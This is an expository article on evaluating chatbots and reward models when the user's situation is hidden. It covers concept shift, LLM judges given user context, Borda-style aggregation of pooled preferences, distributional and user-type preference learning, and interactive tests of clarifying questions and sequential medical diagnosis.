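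| Customers | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 45% |
| With expensive tickets | 93% | 88% |
| With cheap tickets | 14% | 8% |

System A leads only when more than 55% of tickets are flexible, so within each price group the ranking is now the same in both settings, with A better for expensive tickets and C for cheap ones. The ticket type can't be known for certain from the price, but the mix of types can change much less within each price group. This works only while the relationship between price and ticket type stays the same, and a sale on flexible tickets would change it.

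Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that adding variables reduces concept shift if they are informative about the outcome beyond what the inputs and the setting already reveal. Adding these variables also makes the inputs differ more between settings, which can cause other problems.

Reddy and colleagues' benchmark results give proxies only modest support. Using only features that clearly cause the outcome, a model built from decision trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new settings. Adding features that are arguably causes raised this to 76.7%. Adding the rest, which should include most of the pure proxies, raised it only to 77.0% and lowered a neural network's accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. The case for proxies rests more on the proof and on simulations, in which the researchers knew that the added variables depended on the hidden factor.

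General background about a site can also act as a proxy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues studied 7,650 transfers of prediction models between US states in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They turned each census record into text, used a language model to convert the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Adding Wikipedia's description of each state's economy improved the F1 score for predicting public health insurance, which penalises both missed cases and false positives, by 1.4 points on average.

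Zeng and colleagues trained the model further on 32 labelled cases from the new state and used another 32 to choose its settings. This improved performance on the insurance task by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest transfers. An evaluator who suspects hidden context but can't identify it may therefore do better to label a few dozen local cases than to keep searching for the right proxy.

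### What past decisions reveal

Experts' decisions can show that the recorded data lacks something the experts knew. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) pairs cases that have the same recorded inputs and swaps the experts' decisions within each pair. If the experts used only the recorded inputs, apart from random variation, a swap should improve the decisions about as often as it makes them worse. If swaps mostly make them worse, the experts had some information about the outcome that the inputs don't contain.

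They applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The inputs were the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, and the decision was whether to admit the patient to hospital. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or would otherwise have had to come back. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two patients' decisions increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. It made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same outcome or had received the same decision. A split as lopsided as 42 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. With only 100 pairs the split was 5 to 1, which was not conclusive, so the test needs a lot of data.

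Comparing accuracy would have missed this. The physicians made the right decision for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. But that rule would also have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, compared with 1% for the physicians. People can use the recorded facts poorly and still know something important that wasn't recorded.

The missing information may be easy to get. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score ignores whether a patient takes blood thinners, but some patients' electronic records include that. The remedy might be to add a column for it rather than to keep a physician involved. A negative result is ambiguous, because the experts may have overlooked the hidden fact, or the data may contain too few close matches, which is likely when there are many inputs.

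Different decisions in identical cases don't by themselves show that hidden context matters. Alur and colleagues mention a study of juvenile courts in which judges gave longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. A loss can explain why two similar defendants received different sentences, but it carries no information about the defendants. The swap test guards against this by checking whether the decisions predict outcomes.

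The test also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advising, where decisions are meant to affect outcomes. The adapted version checks whether advisers' actions help predict students' later results beyond what administrative data predict. A positive result may mean that advisers noticed which students needed help, but it could also appear if advice helped every student equally and advisers knew nothing beyond the administrative data.

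Even real expertise may make no difference to the choice between systems. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of disease, and a radiologist's reading raises it to 70%. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the reading changes the decision. If treatment is so risky that it is worthwhile only above 83%, the reading is just as informative but does not change the decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) therefore measure how much would be lost by keeping the model's decision after learning what the human knows.

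One study paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists for five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the model's predictions considerably. Among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, only 11.2% had no estimated decision value with the threshold at 50%, but 97.4% had none with it at 83%. Even after a positive swap test, the evaluator should therefore check whether the missing fact would change which output is acceptable.

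Some records contain decisions but no usable outcomes. For such records, *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the experts acted sensibly and estimates how much information must be missing for that to be true. In the paper's example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, B appears to be the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes.

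The method first looks for a single set of goals that best explains the recorded decisions. It then holds those goals fixed and adds an adjustment for each patient that makes some actions more attractive in some situations. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so their average size indicates how much the recorded data leave unexplained. In simulated navigation tasks, the average size was 1.1 or 1.2 when one hidden yes/no fact guided the route, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts.

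Benac and colleagues then analysed 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. With all 15 recorded variables, the shared goals matched 63% of the clinicians' actions. The adjustments, which averaged 5.6 in size, raised this to 89%. When the method used only the time since the start of the stay, the match rose from 55% to 90%, but the adjustments had to be much larger, averaging 13.7. Adding variables that carry little information about treatment reduced the average size only to 13.6.

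The improved match is expected, since the method fits each adjustment to the same patient's decisions. The difference in size is more informative because it suggests which recorded variables the clinicians' decisions depended on. The remaining 5.6 has no natural unit, and nobody knows how much of it reflects bedside observations missing from the database. A clinician's unusual habits or mistakes would also increase this number, because the method treats every unexplained decision as a sensible response to something unrecorded.

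## Judging answers when the user's situation is missing

Even after an airline finds that ticket type matters, it still has to score each chatbot's answers to stored questions, often without knowing which type of ticket the person asking had. It can compare the answers with recorded ones, or ask people or a language model to judge them. Any of these methods can give credit to an answer that would not have helped that person.

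| Scoring method | What it can wrongly reward |
|---|---|
| One reference answer | Guessing the situation that the reference was written for |
| Several references, any of which counts | An answer that is right for somebody, whoever is asking |
| A judge without context | An answer that suits the user the judge imagines, or that merely reads well |
| A judge with context | Visible mentions of the stated facts, whether or not they improve the answer |

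### From reference answers to judges

As the cancellation question showed, scoring against a single reference may give a cautious answer no credit, while accepting any of several references gives confident guesses full credit. The airline could keep several references and still score sensibly if it recorded which ticket each one is right for. The score for "yes" or "no" would then be the share of customers for whom that answer is right, rather than a full point. "It depends" still needs its own score, which the airline has to estimate from customers who tried to follow that advice.

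The evaluator also has to decide whether a new answer means the same as a reference answer. A language model can do this cheaply, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects valid ones. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, includes a way to measure both errors. To measure how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, it has the judge compare valid answers with ones that people have marked as wrong. For 72 questions with more than one valid answer, the judge also compares two valid answers, in both orders. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference counts as wrongly rejecting a valid answer. An evaluator could run the same check on a few dozen questions before relying on a judge for thousands.

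A judge can also work without references, but a judge who sees only the question has to imagine who asked it. The airline's employees did this when they labelled questions without seeing the bookings.

### Giving the judges a context

In 2024, Malaviya and colleagues measured how judgments of answers change when judges are told about the user's situation instead of having to imagine it. The models they tested are now old, but the design is still useful. They drew 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test chatbots, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. GPT-4o classified 76% of the queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some in more than one class. The researchers kept the 1,881 queries that three language models all classified as needing more context.

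Language models also wrote the contexts, as follow-up questions with a set of possible answers. For example, a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary led to questions about the budget (economy, mid-range or luxury) and who was travelling. Only questions that all three models rated important were kept, which left about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described one consistent person. When 251 people checked the contexts for 154 queries, majorities rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

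The researchers compared three pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ranks. In the first setting, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it, and in the third, the models also had it when they wrote their answers. Three people judged each comparison for 100 queries per pair, and five language models served as automated judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

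| Pair | Judges | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Automated | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet – Llama-3.1-405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Automated | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma-2-27B – Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Automated | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

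Without context, human judges preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 48.8% to 40.2%. When both the models and the judges had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 52.8% to 33.0%. When only the judges had it, they still preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash, and their choice of winner did not change in any of the three pairs. It changed in two pairs only when the models had the context too. At least part of the change therefore reflects how well each model used the extra information, rather than judges evaluating the same answers better.

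With automated judges, by contrast, giving the context only to the judges changed the winner in all three pairs, although one pair had been nearly tied. These judges also almost stopped declaring ties, while people declared more. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that automated judges check the stated facts one by one, which magnifies small differences in how each answer uses those facts.

The human results are based on few cases. Without context, the percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash correspond to 33 and 40 wins. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance about half the time. When everyone had context, the counts were 48 and 30, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

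Context also increased agreement among the judges, measured as the average share who gave the most common verdict. Agreement rose by 3 to 9 points among people, but only the largest gain, for Claude and Llama, was statistically significant. Among automated judges it rose by 3 to 11 points, and every gain was significant. Even three judges who flipped coins between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or about 69% if each also called a tie one time in ten. People without context scored between 66% and 71%, so their agreement may have been close to chance. With context, people also gave fewer reasons that concerned only style, clarity or length.

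The contexts describe hypothetical users rather than the people who asked each question. GPT-4o chose the answers, so their frequencies may not match the real distribution of contexts, P(u|x), and a win rate averaged over them may differ from the win rate among real users. Few users give nine facts about themselves before they get a reply, and the researchers didn't test how the results depend on the number of facts.

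An evaluator who copies the design should give the models the same information they will have in use, and give the judges everything that affects whether an answer is acceptable. If the airline's chatbot won't have access to bookings, a test that puts the ticket type in its prompt will give it credit for using information it won't have.

### Results on newer models

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and financial advice. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, for example someone with debts, a chronic illness and no family nearby. An automated judge rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for one of these clients. For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3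 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile. For the least vulnerable clients, the average stayed the same or rose slightly.

Users who explain their situation may close only part of this gap. The researchers asked people which facts they would mention, and added one, three or five of them to the prompts. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile would have given. Nobody compared the judge's ratings with those of experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The scores of all three models fell in much the same way, so the study is evidence about how safe the advice is but not about which model to choose.

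In a study of programming help, the ranking of two models depended on the user for whom their answers were judged. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had automated judges compare answers on behalf of four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. If only one of two programs worked, it won. Otherwise, the judges weighed qualities such as clarity and tone by their importance to that user. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of cases when judged for the beginner and 91% when judged for the advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to be brief, while the smaller model explained everything like a tutor.

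The researchers then rewrote the prompts to include the user's context. GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 77% for the beginner and fell to 58% for the advanced developer, whereas neutral rewording left both rates almost unchanged. For the beginner, the smaller model won when only the judges saw the profile, but GPT-5.1 won when the models saw it too. Which test is right depends on whether beginners will say that they are beginners. The size of these swings is somewhat doubtful because two of the three judges were the competing models. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the judges on the original prompts, but their check on the personalised prompts was too small to be conclusive.

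Many assistants now store past conversations, so a fact can be available to a system without being in the prompt. In *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on personal consumer tasks, removing the background information supplied with a task lowered scores substantially, while removing past conversations and memories had much less effect. Moving the background facts into old conversations lowered scores about as much as deleting them. An evaluator who gives a system the relevant facts directly will therefore overestimate how well it performs when it has to find them.

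Judges have trouble with such histories too. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) presents 403 scenarios, each with a long conversation history, one good reply and one reply with a planted error. In one scenario, a user first insists on an online-only option but later prefers a mix of online and in-person, so a reply can go wrong by ignoring the new preference or by following the old one. On a sample of 100 scenarios, people recognised 94% of the replies that neglected a relevant fact, while the best language model with published results recognised 64%. That model was better than people at spotting facts that should not have been used (70% against 56%), but it also objected to 26% of the good replies, compared with about 6% for people.

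Across the five models tested as judges, 27% of the replies that neglected a relevant preference were misclassified as having used information that didn't apply. Highlighting the relevant passages helped only slightly, so finding the facts was not the main difficulty. But the judges did need the history, since deleting the relevant passages raised the rate of false objections by 55 percentage points, while deleting the same number of irrelevant passages raised it by 2.

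Judges picked the good reply in 89% of pairs when they compared replies side by side, but scoring each reply on its own put the good one ahead in only 63%. This is the most useful result for someone choosing between systems. The 89% is probably optimistic, because two real candidates will usually differ less clearly than a good reply and a deliberately damaged one. Context also doesn't help with every kind of question. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that adding an explanation of the user's request consistently improved automated safety judgments on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another, multilingual set.

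### How pooled preferences rank answers

Evaluators often collect comparisons from many people and combine them into one ranking. Developers do the same when they train a reward model, a program that scores answers and so can grade a chatbot or guide its training. The usual method gives each answer a score s so that the predicted probability of answer a beating answer b is

P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

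Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes one underlying scale of quality with some noise, an assumption that fails when people prefer different answers because their situations differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in this case, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer from the pool. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

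The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must match its actual wins, apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite:

Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)) + c · s(a) = Σ_b p(a, b).

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons with b that a actually won, c is a small positive constant from the penalty, and both sums count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. Every answer is compared with the same pool, so the left side is the same increasing function of s(a) for all of them. An answer with more actual wins therefore has a higher score.

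To see how this can go wrong, suppose 30% of the people who ask the coffee question have high blood pressure, and everyone prefers the answer that benefits them more. The benefits below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Benefit without high blood pressure (70%) | Benefit with it (30%) | Average benefit | Win rate, three answers | Win rate, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
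| Praise only | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 70% | 70% |
| Praise with a caution | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 65% | 77% |
| Warning only | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 15% | 43% |
| Long-winded warning | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | – | 10% |

With the first three answers in the pool, the one that only praises coffee ranks first. It beats each of the other two 70% of the time, while praise with a caution beats plain praise 30% of the time and always beats the warning. Yet praise with a caution has the highest average benefit, because most people get one point less from it than from plain praise, and the rest get nine points more.

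Adding a fourth answer, the long-winded warning, reverses the order of the top two, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. Praise with a caution beats the warning every time, while plain praise beats it only 70% of the time, so their win rates are now 77% and 70% respectively. Similarly, the order of two systems on a leaderboard may depend on which others are in the pool. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena effectively rank by Borda scores when they combine votes.

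Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the users' own rankings. The count therefore gives little weight to very large gains and losses. This hurts the people with high blood pressure here, but it can also help, because ranking by average benefit can let a small group with extreme preferences decide for everyone. Choosing between the two methods is partly a question of values.

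Borda counts also give people a reason to label answers dishonestly. In the pool of four, people without high blood pressure could put plain praise back in first place by claiming to prefer the short warning to praise with a caution, whose win rate would then fall from 77% to 53%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, lists such manipulation among the expected problems of training on pooled preferences, along with the loss of rare but important preferences.

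A better way to count the votes would not solve the whole problem. Gölz and colleagues study the worst case, using β to measure how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and β is 5, a person picks the better answer 92% of the time when the two differ by 0.5. With these values and only one comparison per person, every counting rule achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit in some population, even with unlimited data. Borda counts can do worse. A rule that picks at random among strong answers, with carefully chosen probabilities, comes close to the limit. Results in real populations may be much better than the worst case. In the coffee example, the Borda winner with three answers achieves 78% of the best average.

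The direct remedy is to ask people how much an answer helped them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit, even when the context is hidden. This assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is doubtful. A plain question such as "Did this solve your problem?" is less open to this objection, and it measures whether the answer was acceptable, which is what the airline wanted to know.

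### Estimating the spread or the type of user

Often the comparisons already exist and nobody can go back to ask for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores in place of a single one. In its simplest form, answer a has a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

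where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. A wide range marks an answer on which people disagree, possibly because of something unrecorded. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²),

which is the share of the variation in scores that the recorded answers explain.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons published by Anthropic. For half of the data, people had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers withheld which instruction applied, so it became hidden context. With the simpler version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the other version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method thus detected the mixture,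 but the two versions give such different values for the same data that a single r² means little on its own. Checking whether r² drops when two sources are merged is more informative. Ordinary inconsistency among labellers also widens the ranges, so a low r² doesn't prove that a fact is missing.

The researchers also tested whether the ranges were useful by counting how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The distributional models did worse when replies were ranked by average score, at 31% and 32%. But when the researchers ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each range, which penalises anything that some labellers would strongly reject, the rates fell to 20% and 13%. Accuracy at recognising helpful replies to harmless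 prompts fell only slightly, from about 68% to 66%. An evaluator could use the same cautious score when a bad answer would do far more harm than a dull one.

A range shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. Suppose half the users love answer 1 and the other half hate it, and the same is true of answer 2. If the same people love both, a system that gives both answers gives the other half two bad answers. If different people love each, everyone gets one good answer and one bad one. The ranges are identical in both cases. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and proposes learning a set of scoring functions, each meant to fit one group.

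The method starts with many candidate functions and puts the recorded comparisons in random order. It discards the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the next one wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that all the remaining candidates get wrong. The remaining candidate joins the next generation. Repeating this with new random orders favours functions that fit different compatible sets of preferences, and small random changes supply new candidates. The method doesn't need to know which labels came from the same person. On the test with trick prompts, it preferred the harmful reply in 18% of cases by average score and 15% by a cautious score, which is better than the ordinary model but no better than the best distributional result.

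Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead use the fact that one person usually labels several comparisons. One part of their model turns a few of a person's labelled comparisons into a short list of numbers that describes the type of user, and another part uses those numbers as an extra input when scoring an answer. A new user has to label a few comparisons (two to eight in the tests with language models) before the system can adapt.

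With two simulated types of user, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, this model predicted about 75% of choices correctly, while ordinary and distributional models were right about 50% of the time. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. These gaps overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. With two types, that left only direct disagreements, on which no single ranking could do much better than chance. In a simpler test about favourite pets that kept the shared preferences, the ordinary model reached 95% and the user-type model reached 100%. All of these experiments used small language models that are now several years old.

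Distributional models are suited to finding questions where context may matter, which people can then examine by hand. With user-type models, evaluators can compute separate scores for each type if the records show which labels came from the same person. None of these methods can show how common each type will be among future users, because the labels reflect only the mix of people who gave them.

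### A single score or one for each kind of user

Scoring answers without any context still has real advantages. It takes few resources, and different organisations can compare their results, whereas Itzhak and colleagues note that the findings of personal tests are hard to compare or transfer between settings. Kempermann and colleagues argue for testing with context, but concede that there are so many possible combinations of users and questions that full coverage may be intractable. Invented contexts also introduce errors, as do the judges who apply them.

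The evidence that a common ranking fails most individuals is also weaker than it first appears. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry method, the average correlation was 0.04, which would mean that the common ranking barely predicts a typical user's preferences. But each user had submitted only about 59 queries across 20 models, so each model appeared roughly six times per user. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. Another rating method, Elo, gave an average correlation of 0.43 on the same votes, so much of the apparent disagreement depends on how the method handles sparse data. The study would be more convincing if it had simulated users with identical preferences and shown that their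 rankings agreed much better.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) built leaderboards for stated preferences (*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*). They found contradictory preferences among more than 10,000 subjective queries, and their leaderboards for opposing preferences were strongly negatively correlated. This shows that model rankings can reverse when the criteria do, but it doesn't show how many users hold each preference.

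The best argument against a default score is that leaving out the context doesn't make the score neutral. The judge still assumes some kind of user, and the system's answer is in effect written for one. When Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of people, the ratings were highest for Western users, people with higher incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed moderately with these for age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income pattern is doubtful. If the pattern for culture is real, a default score mostly measures how well a system serves the people its default answers already suit.

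An evaluator can report a single headline score and still account for users' situations. The systems receive only what users normally type, and judges rate the answers for a sample of real users whose situations are known. The average rating estimates the value defined earlier for a stated mix of people. Unless the same system leads in every important group, the evaluator should also publish each group's scores. A system that scores 40 points worse for 5% of its users loses only 2 points overall, and could make that up with slightly better wording for everyone else.

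## Testing whether a system obtains the context it lacks

If a chatbot isn't given a customer's ticket type, it can ask for it, infer it from clues in the message, or assume one. Grading a single reply to a stored question can't show which of these works best over a whole conversation.

Suppose the airline considers another candidate, system D. If a customer asks about cancellation without stating the ticket type, D asks "Is your ticket flexible or basic?" and answers after the customer replies, while A answers as if the ticket were flexible. Both systems answer correctly if the customer's message states the ticket type. If 60% of tickets are flexible, the results depend heavily on the evaluation method.

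| What the evaluator does | A (assumes) | D (asks) |
|---|---|---|
| States the ticket type in every question | 100% | 100% |
| Omits it and grades the first reply | 60% | 0% |
| Omits it and simulates a customer who knows it | 60% | 100% |
| Observes real customers, 55% of whom find it | 60% | 55% |

Test questions that already include all the context make the two systems look equal, because the systems differ in how they handle missing context. Grading only the first reply gives D no credit, because that reply is a question. A simulated customer answers the question and lets D finish, but with real customers the question fails for the same 45% who gave up on C's advice. The simulation therefore puts D 40 points ahead of A, when A is actually 5 points better.

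Evaluators testing systems that infer the missing fact need to keep stored questions in their original wording. A customer's mention of "the cheap fare" strongly suggests the ticket type, and rewriting the question in a standard form would delete that clue.

### Building an interactive test

Evaluators usually start with a complete case whose answer is known, then remove some of the facts. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) does this with business queries about products, sites and dates. The versions given to the system range from "What is the forecast?" to "What is the forecast for product SKU123?", which lacks only the site and date. *When and What to Ask* (2026) lists every missing point for each question, so a grader can check which ones the system raised. Its second set of questions contains false claims that the system has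 to correct, which would matter to the airline if customers misremember their tickets.

Some questions should stay complete. If every question in the test lacks something, a system that always asks will look better than it is.

Next, the evaluator needs a simulated user, normally another language model that holds the hidden facts and reveals them when asked. In *MIRA-Math* (2026), which tests systems on mathematical problems, the simulated user has a fixed list of facts and must respond to each request by giving one of them or declining. The evaluator can count the useful requests from a log of these responses, but the count can be wrong because the language model decides whether a request matches a listed fact.

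The conversation runs until the system commits to an answer or reaches a limit. A simple score for one conversation is

score = r − c · q − h · w,

where r is again 1 for an acceptable output and 0 otherwise, q is the number of questions, and c is the cost of each question to the user. The last term subtracts a harm h if the system acted on a wrong assumption (w = 1).

With the real customers in the table and c = 0.02, D averages 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. A asks nothing but wrongly assumes a flexible ticket in 40% of cases, so it averages 0.60 − 0.40h. A scores higher if a wrong "yes" does no harm beyond failing to help, but D scores higher once h exceeds 0.175. h could easily exceed that if a wrong "yes" leads someone to cancel a ticket and lose the fare. Because the choice of c and h can decide the ranking, the evaluator should also report the three parts separately.

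### When instructions arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives an instruction gradually. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn.

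The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions came from six tasks, including writing code, answering arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They gave 15 models each instruction in three forms (the original, the pieces one at a time, and all the pieces at once as a list) and ran every combination ten times. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

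On average, scores were 39% lower when the facts arrived gradually. Scores with the list were about 95% of the original ones, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The split version also gave models an advantage, since they could make several attempts and a correct one ended the conversation. Models tended to propose a full solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that first attempt.

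The results also varied more between runs. For each instruction, the researchers measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores across the ten runs. The average gap more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile scores fell by only 16%. An evaluator who runs each conversation once could therefore rank two systems largely by luck.

For someone choosing a model, the scores for individual tasks are the most useful evidence. On a task that required writing commands to call other software, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 with complete instructions, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 83.5. When the same instructions arrived in pieces, Gemini scored 36.3 and Haiku scored 55.9. Across all 15 models, the ranking with complete instructions was a poor guide to the ranking with instructions in pieces for this task (the rank correlation works out at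 about 0.54), but a good one for writing code (about 0.95).

These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the average loss may be quite different for current ones. Laban and colleagues think they underestimated the problem, because their simulated users always supplied everything needed in the end. But they acknowledge that revealing one small fact at a time can seem unrealistic, so they also tested two models on 31 instructions split into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable even with two pieces.

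The test measures whether a system can use facts that arrive late, but not whether it would have obtained them by asking. The simulated user provides the next fact whether or not the system asks a question, and a question affects only which fact comes next.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measures how often a model asks a clarifying question when details have been removed from a query. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, asked one in at most 2% of cases when no prompt encouraged it to. Two people who judged 100 of the queries thought that at least 96% of the partly vague ones and all of the fully vague ones called for a question. These human figures may be somewhat high, because the judges saw the complete query next to the vague one and could easily spot what was missing, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A sentence in a system's instructions might change how often it asks,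 so the evaluator should test each candidate with the instructions it will have in use.

### A test that withholds the findings

In medical benchmarks, the model has often received the whole case before giving a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A system or physician can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis.

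A language model that the researchers call the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work". At first it replied "Not Available" to requests for anything that the published case didn't mention, which revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive and discouraged reasonable alternatives. The researchers therefore had it invent realistic results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including invented ones, and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

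Another language model compared each diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if the treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also added up the estimated price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. With o3 as that model, it was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397. The two were almost equally accurate, so an evaluator who ignored the cost of obtaining facts would have missed the main difference between them.

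Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026, alongside the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The comparison was with individual physicians, not teams of specialists.

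These are strong results for a system that had to obtain most of the facts itself. But the Gatekeeper is a much better source than most patients, because it has the complete file and replies in clinical language. The study shows that the system can choose good questions and tests when the answers are reliable. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to the system directly.

### The same models with members of the public

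In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people have to provide the facts to an LLM. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the answers. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

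The researchers also gave the models the complete scenarios directly and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. The table shows how often at least one such condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers from the complete case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
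| The participant gives one as a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The scenarios, models and lists of relevant conditions are the same throughout, so the two drops show where the losses occur. The first, about 26 points on average, occurs before any correct suggestion appears. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop, at least 31 points for every model, occurs after a correct suggestion has appeared. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

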